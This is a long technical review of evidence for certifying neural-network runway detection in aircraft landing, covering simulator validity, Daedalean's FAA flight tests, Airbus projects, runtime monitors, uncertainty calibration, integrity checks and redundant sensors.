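An estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ relies on the network failing as often in real snow as in simulated snow. If the true failure rate in snow is 20% rather than 5%, the estimate is four times too low. If the estimate also understates how often snow occurs by a factor of ten, it is 40 times too low.

Authorities already approve flight simulators for training pilots, but a scene realistic enough for a pilot may not be realistic enough for a network. Ducoffe and colleagues placed a photograph of a real approach beside a synthetic copy and noted how similar the surroundings looked. Yet YOLO-RWY scored 0.149 lower on ordinary photographs than on images from LARD's generator. Looking realistic to a person is therefore weak evidence that an image is realistic enough for a network. The relevant test is whether the network makes the same errors on both kinds of image.

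Each simulator puts the same runway in a slightly different place, and engineers have to correct these offsets before they can compare errors. Bougacha and colleagues could not correct the offsets from the simulators' own databases, which were inaccessible, poorly documented or not accurate enough. Engineers would also have to model the aircraft's particular camera, including its exposure control and lens flare, because these determine how low sun affects the image.

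Engineers could then compare the errors in locating the runway corners on paired real and simulated approaches, which requires fewer approaches than comparing failures. Thirty independent pairs determine the average difference in error to within about a fifth of the amount the difference typically varies between approaches. Thirty real approaches in snow without a failure would rule out a failure rate above about 10%, but if the true rate were 5%, as in simulation, thirty approaches would pass without a failure only about one time in five. The pairs should not include photographs that the engineers used to adjust the simulator, for the same reason that developers keep test images out of training.

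Agreement between simulated and real images in one condition is little evidence of agreement in another. A simulator may reproduce dry pavement well but render snow as a uniform white layer, so each rare condition needs its own comparison. Developers would also have to repeat the comparison after retraining, because one network may ignore an unrealistic texture that another relies on, but they could reuse the photographs. None of the published searches includes this comparison. Julian and colleagues suggest using a real aircraft on a taxiway to check X-Plane, but leave that to future work.

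The worst conditions are the hardest to check because crews avoid flying in them. Engineers may have photographs from light snow and use the simulator to predict what happens in heavy snow. The prediction is reasonable as long as the snow only makes the runway markings fainter. Once the snow hides them completely, the network has to rely on other features, and its errors in light snow no longer indicate how it will behave in heavy snow.

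## Flight tests and the state of product approval

Flight tests use a real camera and a real runway, which removes the doubts about simulated images. But developers can fly only a limited number of approaches, and they usually choose the weather. The most detailed public account comes from Daedalean, which flew its landing system in Florida on 31 March 2021 with FAA staff on board. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, its training data and its failures. Daedalean wrote the study for the FAA, so the company was assessing its own product.

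### Two flights in Florida

Daedalean mounted a 12-megapixel camera under the right wing of a Cessna 182, a small propeller aircraft. The camera took six images a second. One network found the runway, and a second analyzed a crop of 128 × 128 pixels. The second network returned six quantities that describe the runway's outline, including the angle between its two sides in the image. Daedalean avoided using the runway's four corners because trees or weather can hide them, and because a small error in one corner causes a large error in height. Conventional software then calculated the pose and smoothed it with a Kalman filter. The guidance appeared on cockpit displays while a pilot from the avionics maker Avidyne flew the aircraft, so the flights did not test automatic landing.

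Daedalean designed the system for daylight and visibility of at least 4 km, at distances between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles (3.7 and 0.6 km) from the runway threshold. The system kept giving guidance from there to touchdown, but Balduzzi and colleagues do not evaluate that guidance.

| Runway | Width | Approaches in the training data | Test approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 23 m | 25 | 4 |
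| Sebastian 23 | 23 m | 2 | 7 |
| Melbourne 9L | 46 m | 4 | 2 |
| Vero Beach 12L | 23 m | None | 4 |
| Vero Beach 12R | 32 m | None | 3 |

The study's summary gives a total of 18 approaches, which apparently leaves out the landing at Melbourne that ended each flight.

The first flight took place around midday in clear weather. On the first approach, guidance began 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within a 0.3° corridor around the GPS track most of the way. Daedalean measured vertical deviation as an angle from a point 1 km beyond the threshold, so 0.3° equals about 24 m of height where guidance began and 8 m at 0.3 nautical miles. ICAO's vertical alert limits for precision approaches range from 10 m to 35 m. Balduzzi and colleagues assume the GPS position could be wrong by 10 m, so the comparison could not reveal errors much smaller than that.

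The second flight began shortly after 18:00, with the sun in the camera's view, and continued past sunset. According to the main text, the system performed well on all three approaches to Vero Beach 12R, which the network had not seen in training. At Sebastian 23, it first engaged at about 1.4 nautical miles. This distance shrank as the light faded but stayed above 1 nautical mile. On the final landing at Melbourne, in light below its stated limits, the system did not detect the runway. The FAA pilots noted that in the evening they could see a runway that the system had missed.

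Daedalean claims in a press release, published by AVweb as *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), that the system spotted an unfamiliar runway from almost 5 km away. That is farther than the engagement distances above (3.5 km and 2.6 km), but spotting a runway is easier than guiding an aircraft to it, and the press release gives no position error at that range.

### Failures in the air

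The study's appendix covers 20 approaches and reports problems in eight of them.

| Problem | Approaches | Guidance given | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the runway during sharp manoeuvres | 3 | Interrupted or extrapolated until the system found the runway again | The computer could run the detector only every 1.4 seconds |
| Never locked on to the intended runway | 1 | None | Several runways were in view |
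| Wrong height and distance | 2 | Correct angles, wrong distances | The database had the wrong runway size |
| Tracked something outside the runway | 2 | Wrong | The monitor for unfamiliar inputs was switched off |

The counts are approximate because the main text and the appendix differ. The main text reports nine approaches on the first flight and eleven on the second, while the appendix reports eleven on the first and nine on the second. The system never locked on during two approaches according to the main text, but only one according to the appendix.

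The case in the last row of the table is the most serious because the system gave wrong guidance without a warning. The appendix places both cases at Vero Beach 12R, but the main text reports good performance on every approach there. If the order in the main text is correct, both happened at Sebastian 23. Daedalean had not finished the monitor in time for the flights. Balduzzi and colleagues write that the current system "easily classifies" the situation and withholds guidance, but they do not report a new flight that confirms this.

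Two such failures in 20 approaches are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The finished system might fail much less often, with its monitor on and fewer deliberate stress tests. But the monitor would have to catch nearly all of these errors, because a 10% failure rate without it is 10,000 times this reference's example total allowance of 10⁻⁵.

The database error affects distance and height estimates because a single camera can't tell a small runway nearby from a large one far away, so the software uses the runway's width from the database to set the scale. If the database listed 30 m for a runway 32 m wide, every distance and height would come out 6% too small. At 3,700 m from the threshold, the estimate would be about 230 m short, although the angles would still be correct. A simulator would not reveal this error if it drew the runway from the same database.

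Between airports, the system also briefly tracked a river as a runway, mistaking two bridges for the runway's ends. An engineer listing runway-like objects for a simulator might well have missed this case.

### Errors on runways absent from training

Daedalean trained and checked the second network with more than 200,000 hand-labelled photographs from 14 airports, plus 30,000 synthetic images. A 90-second approach yields 540 images, so the photographs amount to only about 370 full approaches. Random alterations expanded the training set to around 100 million samples but could not add new runways.

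The photographs also had gaps in coverage. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the permitted range of distance, descent angle and sideways angle into 1,000 cells and found photographs in about 700. The empty cells correspond to situations that are dangerous to fly, so more flying is a poor way to fill them. The dataset had too few images of bad weather and none of runways wider than 50 m or desert surroundings.

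Daedalean did not prepare a test set because of the cost and because the design was not yet final. The published errors therefore come from validation images. The table shows the errors in the angle between the runway's sides for an example from partway through development.

| Validation images | Median error | 95% of errors below | Errors within the network's own predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
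| Random images from the training flights | 0.4° | 1.8° | 78% |
| New approaches to Valkaria, Florida | 0.4° | 1.1° | 75% |
| New approaches to Brno, Czech Republic | 0.9° | 1.9° | 42% |
| Runways absent from training | 1.7° | 6.6° | 22% |

These angles translate into height. For an aircraft on the centreline, the height is

w / (2 × tan(θ/2)),

where w is the runway's width and θ is the angle between its sides. The next table applies the two median errors from Valkaria and the unfamiliar runways to a runway 30 m wide, seen from a 3° path.

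| Distance to the threshold | True height | Estimate with an error of 0.4° | Estimate with an error of 1.7° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,700 m | 194 m | 185 to 203 m | 163 to 240 m |
| 1,850 m | 97 m | 95 to 99 m | 88 to 107 m |
| 556 m | 29 m | 29 m | 28 to 30 m |

The calculation assumes the same angular error at every distance, which probably makes the estimates for long distances too optimistic, because very distant runways were among the network's worst cases. The Kalman filter would average out some of the scatter between images, but not the constant offsets that Balduzzi and colleagues found on the unfamiliar runways. They conclude that the network had memorised some aspects of the runways it was trained on.

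The last column of the error table is more worrying for safety. If a network predicts the spread of its errors correctly and they follow a bell curve, about 68% of them fall within one predicted standard deviation. A share of 22% would mean that the true spread was about 3.6 times the predicted one, so the filter would give the network's estimates far too much weight on the runways least familiar to it. When Balduzzi and colleagues later pooled their validation images, the combined output of four networks appeared to overestimate its errors, so the average again hid a group whose errors were underestimated.

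The statistical guarantee also excludes one runway because its errors were biased. It assumes a million test images with the same errors as the remaining validation images, which the researchers acknowledge is optimistic. Collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flying, or roughly 1,850 approaches, and 20 annotators would need about six weeks to label the images. Even if none of those approaches failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would still be about 0.16% per approach.

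To check what the network had learned, Daedalean blurred either the runway or its surroundings in images from approaches to three airfields. The results were more encouraging. Blurring the runway nearly always caused much larger pose errors, which suggests that the network relied mainly on the runway. At Buochs in Switzerland, however, it relied more on the surroundings as the aircraft came closer. All three airfields had supplied training images, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar ones.

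### What Airbus has published

Airbus made many more test flights than Daedalean but reported much less about them. Its ATTOL project included more than 500 flights, of which only six tested autonomous operation. According to Airbus, each of those six included five take-offs and landings, or 30 landings in total. AIN's *Airbus Demonstrates Autonomous Flight with ATTOL Project* (2020) gives the aircraft type as the A350-1000. *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, from Acubed, an Airbus innovation centre in California, describes training a convolutional network for the project to find the runway.

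The six flights went further than the Florida tests because the aircraft landed automatically. But in its announcement, Airbus did not give position errors, airports or weather, or say whether the pilots ever had to intervene. Even if all 30 landings succeeded and were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 10%.

Information about the later projects is no more specific. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that DragonFly examined how automation could help crews in routine and more complex situations, and that another Airbus project, Auto'Mate, explored cameras, lidar and precise positioning. The magazine doesn't give the number of landings or measured errors for either project. Airbus may have extensive unpublished results, but outsiders cannot use them to judge how the system handles rare conditions.

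### What flying adds to simulation

A longer exposure lets more light into an aircraft's camera, but vibration then blurs the image more. Daedalean used a fixed aperture and limited each exposure to 5 milliseconds, so its evening images were darker than what the pilots saw. For comparison, if vibration turned the LARD 2.0 camera at 10° per second, the image would move by 0.8 pixels in 5 milliseconds and 3 pixels in 20 milliseconds. A simulator can reproduce this darkness and blur only if engineers know how the aircraft shakes and how the camera responds to light.

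A camera mounted on a wing turns slightly as the wing flexes in flight. A turn of 0.1° shifts the runway by 1.5 pixels in the image, and the software could wrongly register that shift as a change in the aircraft's attitude.

Timing problems also show up in flight. The Florida system could run its detector only every 1.4 seconds. Between runs, it estimated the runway's position from the rotation of the image, which worked in gentle flight but failed in sharp turns. Testing the network on stored images, with unlimited time for each, would have missed the problem. Once engineers knew which manoeuvres to include, they could reproduce it on the ground by connecting the actual flight computer to a simulator.

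The flights took place on a single day in Florida, so they could not cover snow or fog. They also used only one camera, one aircraft and three airports, so they would not have revealed faults specific to other cameras or aircraft. The evening sun happened to line up with the approach direction and produced useful glare, but only for a few approaches. Test pilots could seek out snow, fog and glare, but they would have to wait for the weather and could not safely fly in the worst of it.

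### Recording ordinary landings in the background

Airlines could collect data on rare conditions by running a vision system on ordinary flights without connecting it to the pilots' displays or the autopilot, so its errors could not affect the flight. Engineers would later compare its output with the aircraft's actual positions.

The thousand-aircraft fleet in the earlier example makes 1.2 million landings a year. If snow partly covers the markings in 1 landing in 10,000, the fleet would record 120 such landings a year. Within six months, it could collect 59, enough to rule out a failure rate in snow above 5% if all of them went well. Ten equipped aircraft would record only about one such landing a year.

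Storing every image would be expensive. At one byte per pixel, an approach recorded by a camera like Daedalean's takes up about 6.6 gigabytes, and the whole fleet would produce 8 petabytes a year. The aircraft could keep full images only when the network lost the runway, disagreed with another position source or reported a large uncertainty. The uncertainty trigger would miss confident errors, like many of those Daedalean's network made on unfamiliar runways, so the aircraft should also keep a random sample. It should log the outcome of every landing, because failures alone are not enough to calculate a failure rate.

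The required accuracy of the reference position depends on the error engineers are looking for. An ordinary satellite position, accurate to several metres, is enough to show that the network chose a parallel runway 300 m to the side. Checking corner positions requires much greater accuracy. One pixel of the LARD 2.0 camera covers 0.065°, or 0.3 m at a distance of 280 m, and the reference position, surveyed runway corners and recorded attitude must all be more accurate than that. Engineers can get positions to within a few centimetres by combining recorded satellite signals with those from a nearby ground station. They also have to synchronize the clocks, because if the nose is swinging at 5° per second, a 20-millisecond error shifts the expected image by 1.5 pixels.

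People can instead label the runway corners in clear images, which took Daedalean's annotators about 20 seconds per image. But annotators cannot place the corners reliably when snow or fog hides them. The network most needs testing in these conditions, so this is where an independent reference position is most valuable.

Engineers can replay images recorded in flight through each new version of the network, so the recordings remain useful after retraining. But replays cannot show how an autopilot would respond to the network's errors, because the crew or another guidance system flew every recorded approach. The recordings would also include little of the worst weather, because crews divert to avoid it.

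### Has an authority approved one?

As of October 2026, no authority appears to have approved a neural network for landing guidance, but the evidence is indirect. Airbus still treats its system as research, with automated landing a long-term goal, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. The FAA's published research is also at an early stage. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* that existing standards may not be adequate for such software. Their example is a hypothetical system that aligns an aircraft with the centreline after touchdown.

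This evidence does not rule out a little-publicised approval for a small aircraft, or show which applications are open, since companies need not announce them. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Pushing the Envelope* reported that Daedalean considered its software certifiable and expected small private aircraft to adopt it within a few years. That was the company's forecast and is not evidence that anyone had applied for or received approval.

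Daedalean first proposed the system as "non-required safety enhancing equipment", an FAA category for optional equipment, to advise pilots who can see the runway. For this role, Balduzzi and colleagues classify wrong guidance given without a warning as a major failure, which leads to DAL C. If the system steers an aircraft with no pilot involved, they classify the same failure as catastrophic, which leads to DAL A, and they call for an independent check. Only the advisory role fits within EASA's initial limits and the draft ED-324 standard.

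Daedalean and the FAA also wanted to know whether the system could serve as a backup when GPS fails. The Florida flights do not settle this, because the system used GPS to help select the runway before each landing. A test of the backup role would have to begin with GPS switched off, so that the system could use only the camera, the database and the pilot's choice to find and identify the runway.

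## Monitoring the network during the approach

A runtime monitor checks the network's inputs or outputs in flight and rejects those it classifies as unsafe, so the aircraft loses guidance instead of following wrong guidance. On two of the Florida approaches, Daedalean's system tracked something outside the runway while its monitor for unfamiliar inputs was off. If a network gave dangerous guidance in 1 approach in 1,000 and the limit on undetected cases were 1 in 10 million approaches, the monitor could miss only 1 fault in 10,000. Published monitors for runway networks miss a far larger share of faults and also reject many correct outputs.

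### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they examine and built a simple example of each.

An ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft is in the conditions the network was designed for. In the experiment, it compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach cone of the LARD dataset and rejects any image taken outside that cone. The rules are short and explicit, so engineers can verify them as they do other avionics software. The monitor does not check weather or light because LARD does not record them. It also needs the aircraft's position from another source, such as a satellite receiver, which could not provide it if the signal were jammed.

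An out-of-distribution monitor checks the input image and rejects it if it is unlike the training images. This one measures brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It sets a normal range for each property from the training images, excluding a small share of extreme values, such as 1%. It rejects an image if any property is out of range.

An out-of-model-scope monitor checks for signs of failure inside the network or in its output. One such monitor records the values in the network's last layer for every correct detection in training. It sorts these records into groups, and the lowest and highest of each value in a group define a multidimensional box. In flight, the monitor rejects any detection whose values fall outside every box. Dario and colleagues also include conformal prediction and consistency checks on successive outputs in this category.

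### What the monitors caught

The network under test was YOLOv5-n, a reduced version of a common object detector. Dario and colleagues trained it on 6,410 LARD images of 22 runways, all inside the cone, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted a box as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.7, and an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box. By that rule the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. (The figure should be at least 21.9%, because each image contains one runway and the network found 78.1% of them.)

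Three numbers describe each monitor, all of them shares of the whole test set. Safety gain is the share of images that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects. The last column below can be calculated from the other three.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong among accepted images |
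|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD and out-of-distribution | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| ODD and model-scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| Out-of-distribution and model-scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

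With all three monitors on, the residual hazard falls by about half. Most of this reduction comes from rejecting 41% of all images, whether or not the network was right about them. Rejecting the same number at random would give a safety gain of 0.082, compared with 0.097 for the three monitors. The network is still wrong on 17.7% of the images that the monitors accept.

The network was wrong on 38% of the images the model-scope monitor rejected, compared with 20% of the whole test set, so this monitor has some skill. The error rate was 22% on images the ODD monitor rejected and 21% on those the out-of-distribution monitor rejected, and chance could explain both differences from 20%. The three safety gains are nearly additive, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. This evidence is weak, because the gains would also be nearly additive if the three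 monitors rejected images at random.

The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject any image from outside the ODD, even one the network gets right. Test results and proofs don't apply to such images. How much the monitor reduces availability also depends on how many test images lie outside the cone. On a real approach that stayed inside the cone, the reduction would be close to zero.

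The out-of-distribution monitor's rejection rate is harder to justify. If the monitor excluded the lowest and highest 1% of values for each of four properties, it would reject at most 8% of images like those in training. It rejected 19% of the test images, even though they were ordinary daylight renderings from the same software. The most likely reason is that 22 runways vary too little in colour and terrain to define what is normal.

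The published scores also do not separate missing boxes from boxes around the wrong surface, which are much more dangerous. The detector's precision and recall imply that it drew no box on at least a tenth of the images. Any downstream software would need no monitor to detect a missing box.

### Blur, fog and noise

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded all 2,212 images in five ways, at three severity levels. This did not change the aircraft's position or attitude, so the ODD monitor played no part. In the table, "accepted" is the share of all images for which the network's output was wrong but accepted, and "rejected" is the share for which it was right but rejected.

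| Degradation and severity | Wrong, no monitor | Out-of-distribution: accepted / rejected | Model-scope: accepted / rejected | Both: accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 1 | 28.1% | 4.3% / 57.2% | 21.5% / 8.5% | 3.3% / 58.9% |
| Brightness 2 | 45.1% | 0.5% / 53.7% | 32.3% / 9.0% | 0.5% / 53.9% |
| Brightness 3 | 60.5% | 0% / 39.5% | 40.1% / 9.8% | 0% / 39.5% |
| Defocus 1 | 24.6% | 17.3% / 26.7% | 19.2% / 8.2% | 14.1% / 31.7% |
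| Defocus 2 | 42.1% | 0% / 57.9% | 32.7% / 11.6% | 0% / 57.9% |
| Defocus 3 | 61.6% | 0% / 38.4% | 48.6% / 15.4% | 0% / 38.4% |
| Fog 1 | 24.2% | 15.3% / 31.1% | 19.2% / 7.6% | 12.6% / 35.1% |
| Fog 2 | 26.1% | 6.2% / 58.7% | 20.4% / 8.6% | 5.0% / 60.2% |
| Fog 3 | 29.3% | 1.2% / 66.6% | 21.3% / 9.0% | 0.9% / 67.2% |
| Frosted blur 1 | 27.2% | 22.0% / 14.4% | 22.3% / 9.2% | 18.4% / 21.8% |
| Frosted blur 2 | 38.6% | 32.7% / 13.4% | 32.6% / 10.8% | 27.5% / 21.4% |
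| Frosted blur 3 | 40.7% | 12.4% / 43.3% | 32.4% / 10.4% | 10.1% / 46.0% |
| Noise 1 | 31.9% | 0% / 67.9% | 28.0% / 11.4% | 0% / 67.9% |
| Noise 2 | 60.0% | 0% / 40.0% | 56.3% / 14.6% | 0% / 40.0% |
| Noise 3 | 81.6% | 0% / 18.4% | 76.9% / 8.5% | 0% / 18.4% |

The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image in five of the rows with zeros, the rows where it looks excellent. Rejecting everything is sensible in heavy noise, when the network is usually wrong. But in the heaviest fog the network was still right on 71% of images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. Dario and colleagues find a high rejection rate acceptable because such degradations are rare, but that doesn't help an aircraft already in the fog.

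Frosted blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, is the more worrying case. At medium severity, the two monitors together accepted 67% of the images, and the network was wrong on 41% of those, slightly more than the 39% it got wrong overall. Blur of this strength apparently changes the four measured properties too little for most of the images to be rejected. In light fog, too, the network did slightly worse on images the out-of-distribution monitor accepted than on those it rejected.

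The model-scope monitor did badly on heavy noise, accepting 87% of the images although the network was wrong on 89% of them. This may be because it examines the values behind each detected box, so it has nothing to examine when the detector misses the runway. Dario and colleagues suggest instead that noise disturbs both the monitor and the network. They conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems.

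### Corner positions with predicted errors

A yes-or-no monitor discards information, since a blurred corner may still be usable if the filter receives a measure of the blur. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) therefore built a network that predicts each corner coordinate and its standard deviation.

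The network takes a crop of 224 × 224 pixels and produces a coarse grid of scores for each of the four runway corners. The software converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the grid positions. If one cell has a weight of 0.75 and its neighbour 0.25, the predicted corner lies a quarter of the way from the first cell to the second. This is how a coarse grid can give positions finer than one pixel. (An average can also mislead: with equal weights on two plausible corners, the prediction falls between them, where there may be only grass.)

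A separate output of the network supplies the standard deviations. Nobody can label an image with the right standard deviation, so the loss has to teach it indirectly. For one coordinate with an error e and a predicted standard deviation σ, the standard likelihood loss, leaving out a constant, is

loss = e² / (2σ²) + ln σ.

The first term penalises a small σ when the error is large, and the second penalises a large σ. For an error of 2 pixels, the loss is 2.0 if σ is 1, 1.19 if σ is 2, and 1.51 if σ is 4. The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. Over many similar images, the network therefore learns the typical size of its errors on them.

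Valentin and colleagues' printed formula has 2 ln σ where the standard one has ln σ. That version is lowest when σ is 0.71 times the error, so a network trained with it would understate its errors. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026), an Airbus-led study of a similar problem, uses the standard form. The difference may be a misprint, but it may also partly explain why Valentin and colleagues' network was somewhat overconfident.

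The model was trained on 10,093 LARD images and checked on 1,261 others, using three versions of its main network. The mean error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for versions with a conventional output layer. All the versions processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. The typical predicted standard deviation was about 1 pixel, and the share of errors within each predicted range was close to the expected share. Increasing every predicted standard deviation by about 20% would have corrected the remaining overconfidence, which corresponds to about 60% of errors falling within one predicted standard deviation instead of 68%.

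These results are good, but the data were easy. Valentin and colleagues cropped each image so that it contained the whole runway, so the results don't reflect any errors by the detector. They also describe splitting the images at random, so unless they kept runways apart, the training set included other images of nearly all the validation runways. In Daedalean's study, calibration was good on runways used in training but not on new ones.

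Cima and colleagues warn that predicting uncertainty in this way makes sense only for images like those in training, and Klushyn and colleagues state the same limit for their own method. The network learns how large its errors were on its training images, but snow over the markings may cause different kinds of errors. Calibration therefore has to be measured separately in each rare condition, using real landings or a validated simulator.

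The shape of the error distribution also matters because it determines how often large errors occur. Valentin and colleagues assume a bell curve, which fits their data fairly well. Klushyn and colleagues, who tested on everyday photographs, found that a heavier-tailed curve, the Student t, fit the errors best. A bell curve puts about 1 error in 1.7 million beyond five standard deviations. A Student t curve with the same standard deviation and four degrees of freedom (chosen here for illustration) puts 1 in 500 there. A calibration plot can look nearly perfect in the middle without showing this difference in the tails, where rare failures occur.

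Klushyn and colleagues add output layers to a trained network to estimate its errors, then scale those estimates using separate images. This method is attractive for certification because the original network is unchanged and predicts the same corners, so adding the estimates need not invalidate earlier tests of those predictions.

### Checking that the corners fit the runway

Because a network can give wrong outputs with high confidence on unfamiliar images, Valentin and colleagues added a check that compares the four corners with each other. They adapted it from receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which is used in satellite navigation. A receiver normally picks up more satellites than it needs to find its position. If one satellite sends a wrong signal, no position fits all the measurements, so the receiver can detect the fault.

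Four corners give eight pixel coordinates, and pose has six unknowns, so two measurements are left over for the check. The software finds the pose that best fits the predicted corners and calculates where the real corners would appear from there. It divides each mismatch by the predicted standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. If the errors follow the predicted bell curves, this sum s follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, for which

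probability that s exceeds T = e^(−T/2).

The standard test rejects the image when s is above a threshold T. A threshold of 13.8 rejects 1 fault-free image in 1,000, and a threshold of 23 rejects 1 in 100,000.

The algorithm in Valentin and colleagues' paper does the reverse. It calculates the height of the chi-square curve at s and rejects the image if that height is above a threshold. With two degrees of freedom, the height is ½ × e^(−s/2), which is greatest when the corners fit perfectly. With a threshold of 0.05, the algorithm would reject a good fit with s = 1, where the height is 0.30, and accept a terrible one with s = 20, where it is 0.00002. Their text describes the correct rule, and so does *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, a later study by some of the same researchers. The error is therefore almost certainly a slip in writing, but a monitor programmed from the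 printed algorithm would accept the faults.

Reversing the inequality would fix the rule for four corners but not in general. More keypoints add degrees of freedom, which makes the curve low near zero as well, so the rule would reject images that fit unusually well. The check should use the probability of exceeding s rather than the height of the curve.

Overconfidence raises the number of false alarms. If the true standard deviations are 20% larger than predicted, a threshold meant to reject 1 fault-free image in 100,000 rejects about 1 in 3,000. If they are 3.6 times as large, as Daedalean's figures implied for unfamiliar runways, it rejects 41%. The extra false alarms are useful for detecting a badly calibrated network, provided that the errors are scattered.

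Valentin and colleagues tested the check on one type of fault. In one image, the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close, so they imposed the same error on all the validation images. The sums for the altered images were clearly separate from those for the normal images. The researchers do not give a false-alarm rate or a miss rate, and the result probably depends on distance. With the LARD 2.0 camera at 6,000 m, moving the far end of a 3,000 m runway by 184 m shifts its corners by only about 0.7 pixels. That is less than a typical predicted standard deviation, so the check would rarely detect the error.

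### Errors that fit a possible pose

For a flat surface with four corners, the two spare measurements can only be used to check whether the corners are right angles and whether the ratio of length to width matches the database. This check does not test the surface's size or position, so it misses several of the errors that matter most for landing.

If the network accurately marks the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions, the software finds a pose that fits them, and s is as small as on a correct approach. The same is true of a smaller surface with the same proportions. If the database lists a runway of 3,000 × 45 m and the network marks a strip of 2,000 × 30 m, the corners fit a pose that puts the aircraft at 1.5 times its true distance from the threshold and 1.5 times its true height.

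Suppose instead that all four corners shift 20 pixels to the right. With the LARD 2.0 camera, this looks almost exactly like a 1.3° turn of the aircraft to the left, so the fitted pose changes to match the shifted corners and leaves little mismatch to detect. If inertial sensors supply the attitude, only three unknowns remain, which leaves five spare measurements. At 6,000 m from a 3,000 m runway, no sideways displacement moves the near and far corners by the same number of pixels. The best fit leaves mismatches of 3 to 5 pixels, and with standard deviations of 1 pixel they add about 62 to s. With five spare measurements, the threshold for 1 false alarm in 1,000 is 20.5, so the check would nearly always catch the shift.

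Inertial sensors do not help much in the earlier example of a network that marks the outer edges of 7.5 m shoulders. At 6,000 m, the near corners move outward by 1.1 pixels and the far corners by 0.7. The squared mismatches add up to only about 3.5, even before the software adjusts the pose to fit the shifted corners.

Valentin and colleagues concede that the check performs worse as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect the fault if they are perfectly correlated. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* expresses this limitation mathematically. The fit absorbs any combination of errors that a change of pose could have produced, however large, so without further assumptions the bound on undetected position error is infinite. To get a finite bound, the paper's method lists specific faults, assigns each a probability, and sets aside a small allowance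 for combinations that it does not check. The system declares itself unavailable when this bound, called the protection level, exceeds the alert limit.

The method is therefore only as reliable as its list of possible faults. Classical RAIM assumes at most one faulty measurement, as *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) points out, whereas a single image feature supplies two or three. Treating each corner as one possible fault solves that problem, but snow that hides one long edge still displaces two corners together, and choosing the wrong runway displaces all four. More keypoints tighten the bound for isolated mistakes, since 20 points leave 34 spare measurements. But a network that has picked the wrong runway will probably put all 20 points on it.

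### What a second channel adds

Catching such errors takes a source that does not share the camera's mistake. Suppose two channels each give wrong guidance in 1 landing in 100,000. If they fail independently, both fail in the same landing with a probability of

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that makes the other fail too. The probability becomes

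0.01 × 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is 1,000 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. Making both channels ten times more reliable would reduce it only to 10⁻⁸. A third channel would not help at all if it shared the same causes. To get below 10⁻⁹ with these two channels, shared causes would have to account for fewer than 1 failure in 10,000.

Demonstrating that from experience is impractical. By the 3/n rule, an applicant would need about 30,000 failures of one channel during which the other kept working. At one failure per 100,000 landings, that would take three billion landings. The applicant has to argue from the physics of the sensors instead, and look for shared causes of failure one by one.

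Two channels can fail together even when neither affects the other. Suppose two channels use separate cameras and different networks, and each channel fails in 10% of landings when snow partly covers the markings and never otherwise. If such snow occurs in 1 landing in 10,000, each channel has an overall failure rate of 10⁻⁵. Even if the failures within snowy landings are independent, both channels fail in 1% of those landings, or 10⁻⁶ of all landings. That is 10,000 times the 10⁻¹⁰ given by multiplying the two overall rates.

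The most useful second source depends on which error it has to expose.

| Second source | What can mislead or disable it along with the camera | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Same camera and network again | Snow, glare, fog, unfamiliar markings, gaps in the training data | Protection against broken hardware |
| Infrared camera | Dirt or ice on a shared window, dense fog | A view at night or against the sun |
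| Satellite receiver | Wrong runway coordinates, if both use them; a shared computer | Identifies the runway, unless jammed |
| Inertial sensors | A wrong starting position taken from the camera | Attitude, and position for a limited time |
| Radio altimeter | A shared computer or power supply | Height, but no sideways position |
| ILS receiver | A shared computer or power supply | An independent path, at equipped airports only |

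A radio altimeter would expose an approach to the smaller strip with the right proportions, because the height estimated from the camera would be 50% greater than the measured height. It would not detect an approach to a parallel runway at the same elevation. A satellite receiver would detect that error immediately, unless it was jammed. If an inertial system drifts by one nautical mile an hour, its position is off by about 300 m after ten minutes without a satellite fix, which is the distance to the parallel runway in the earlier example.

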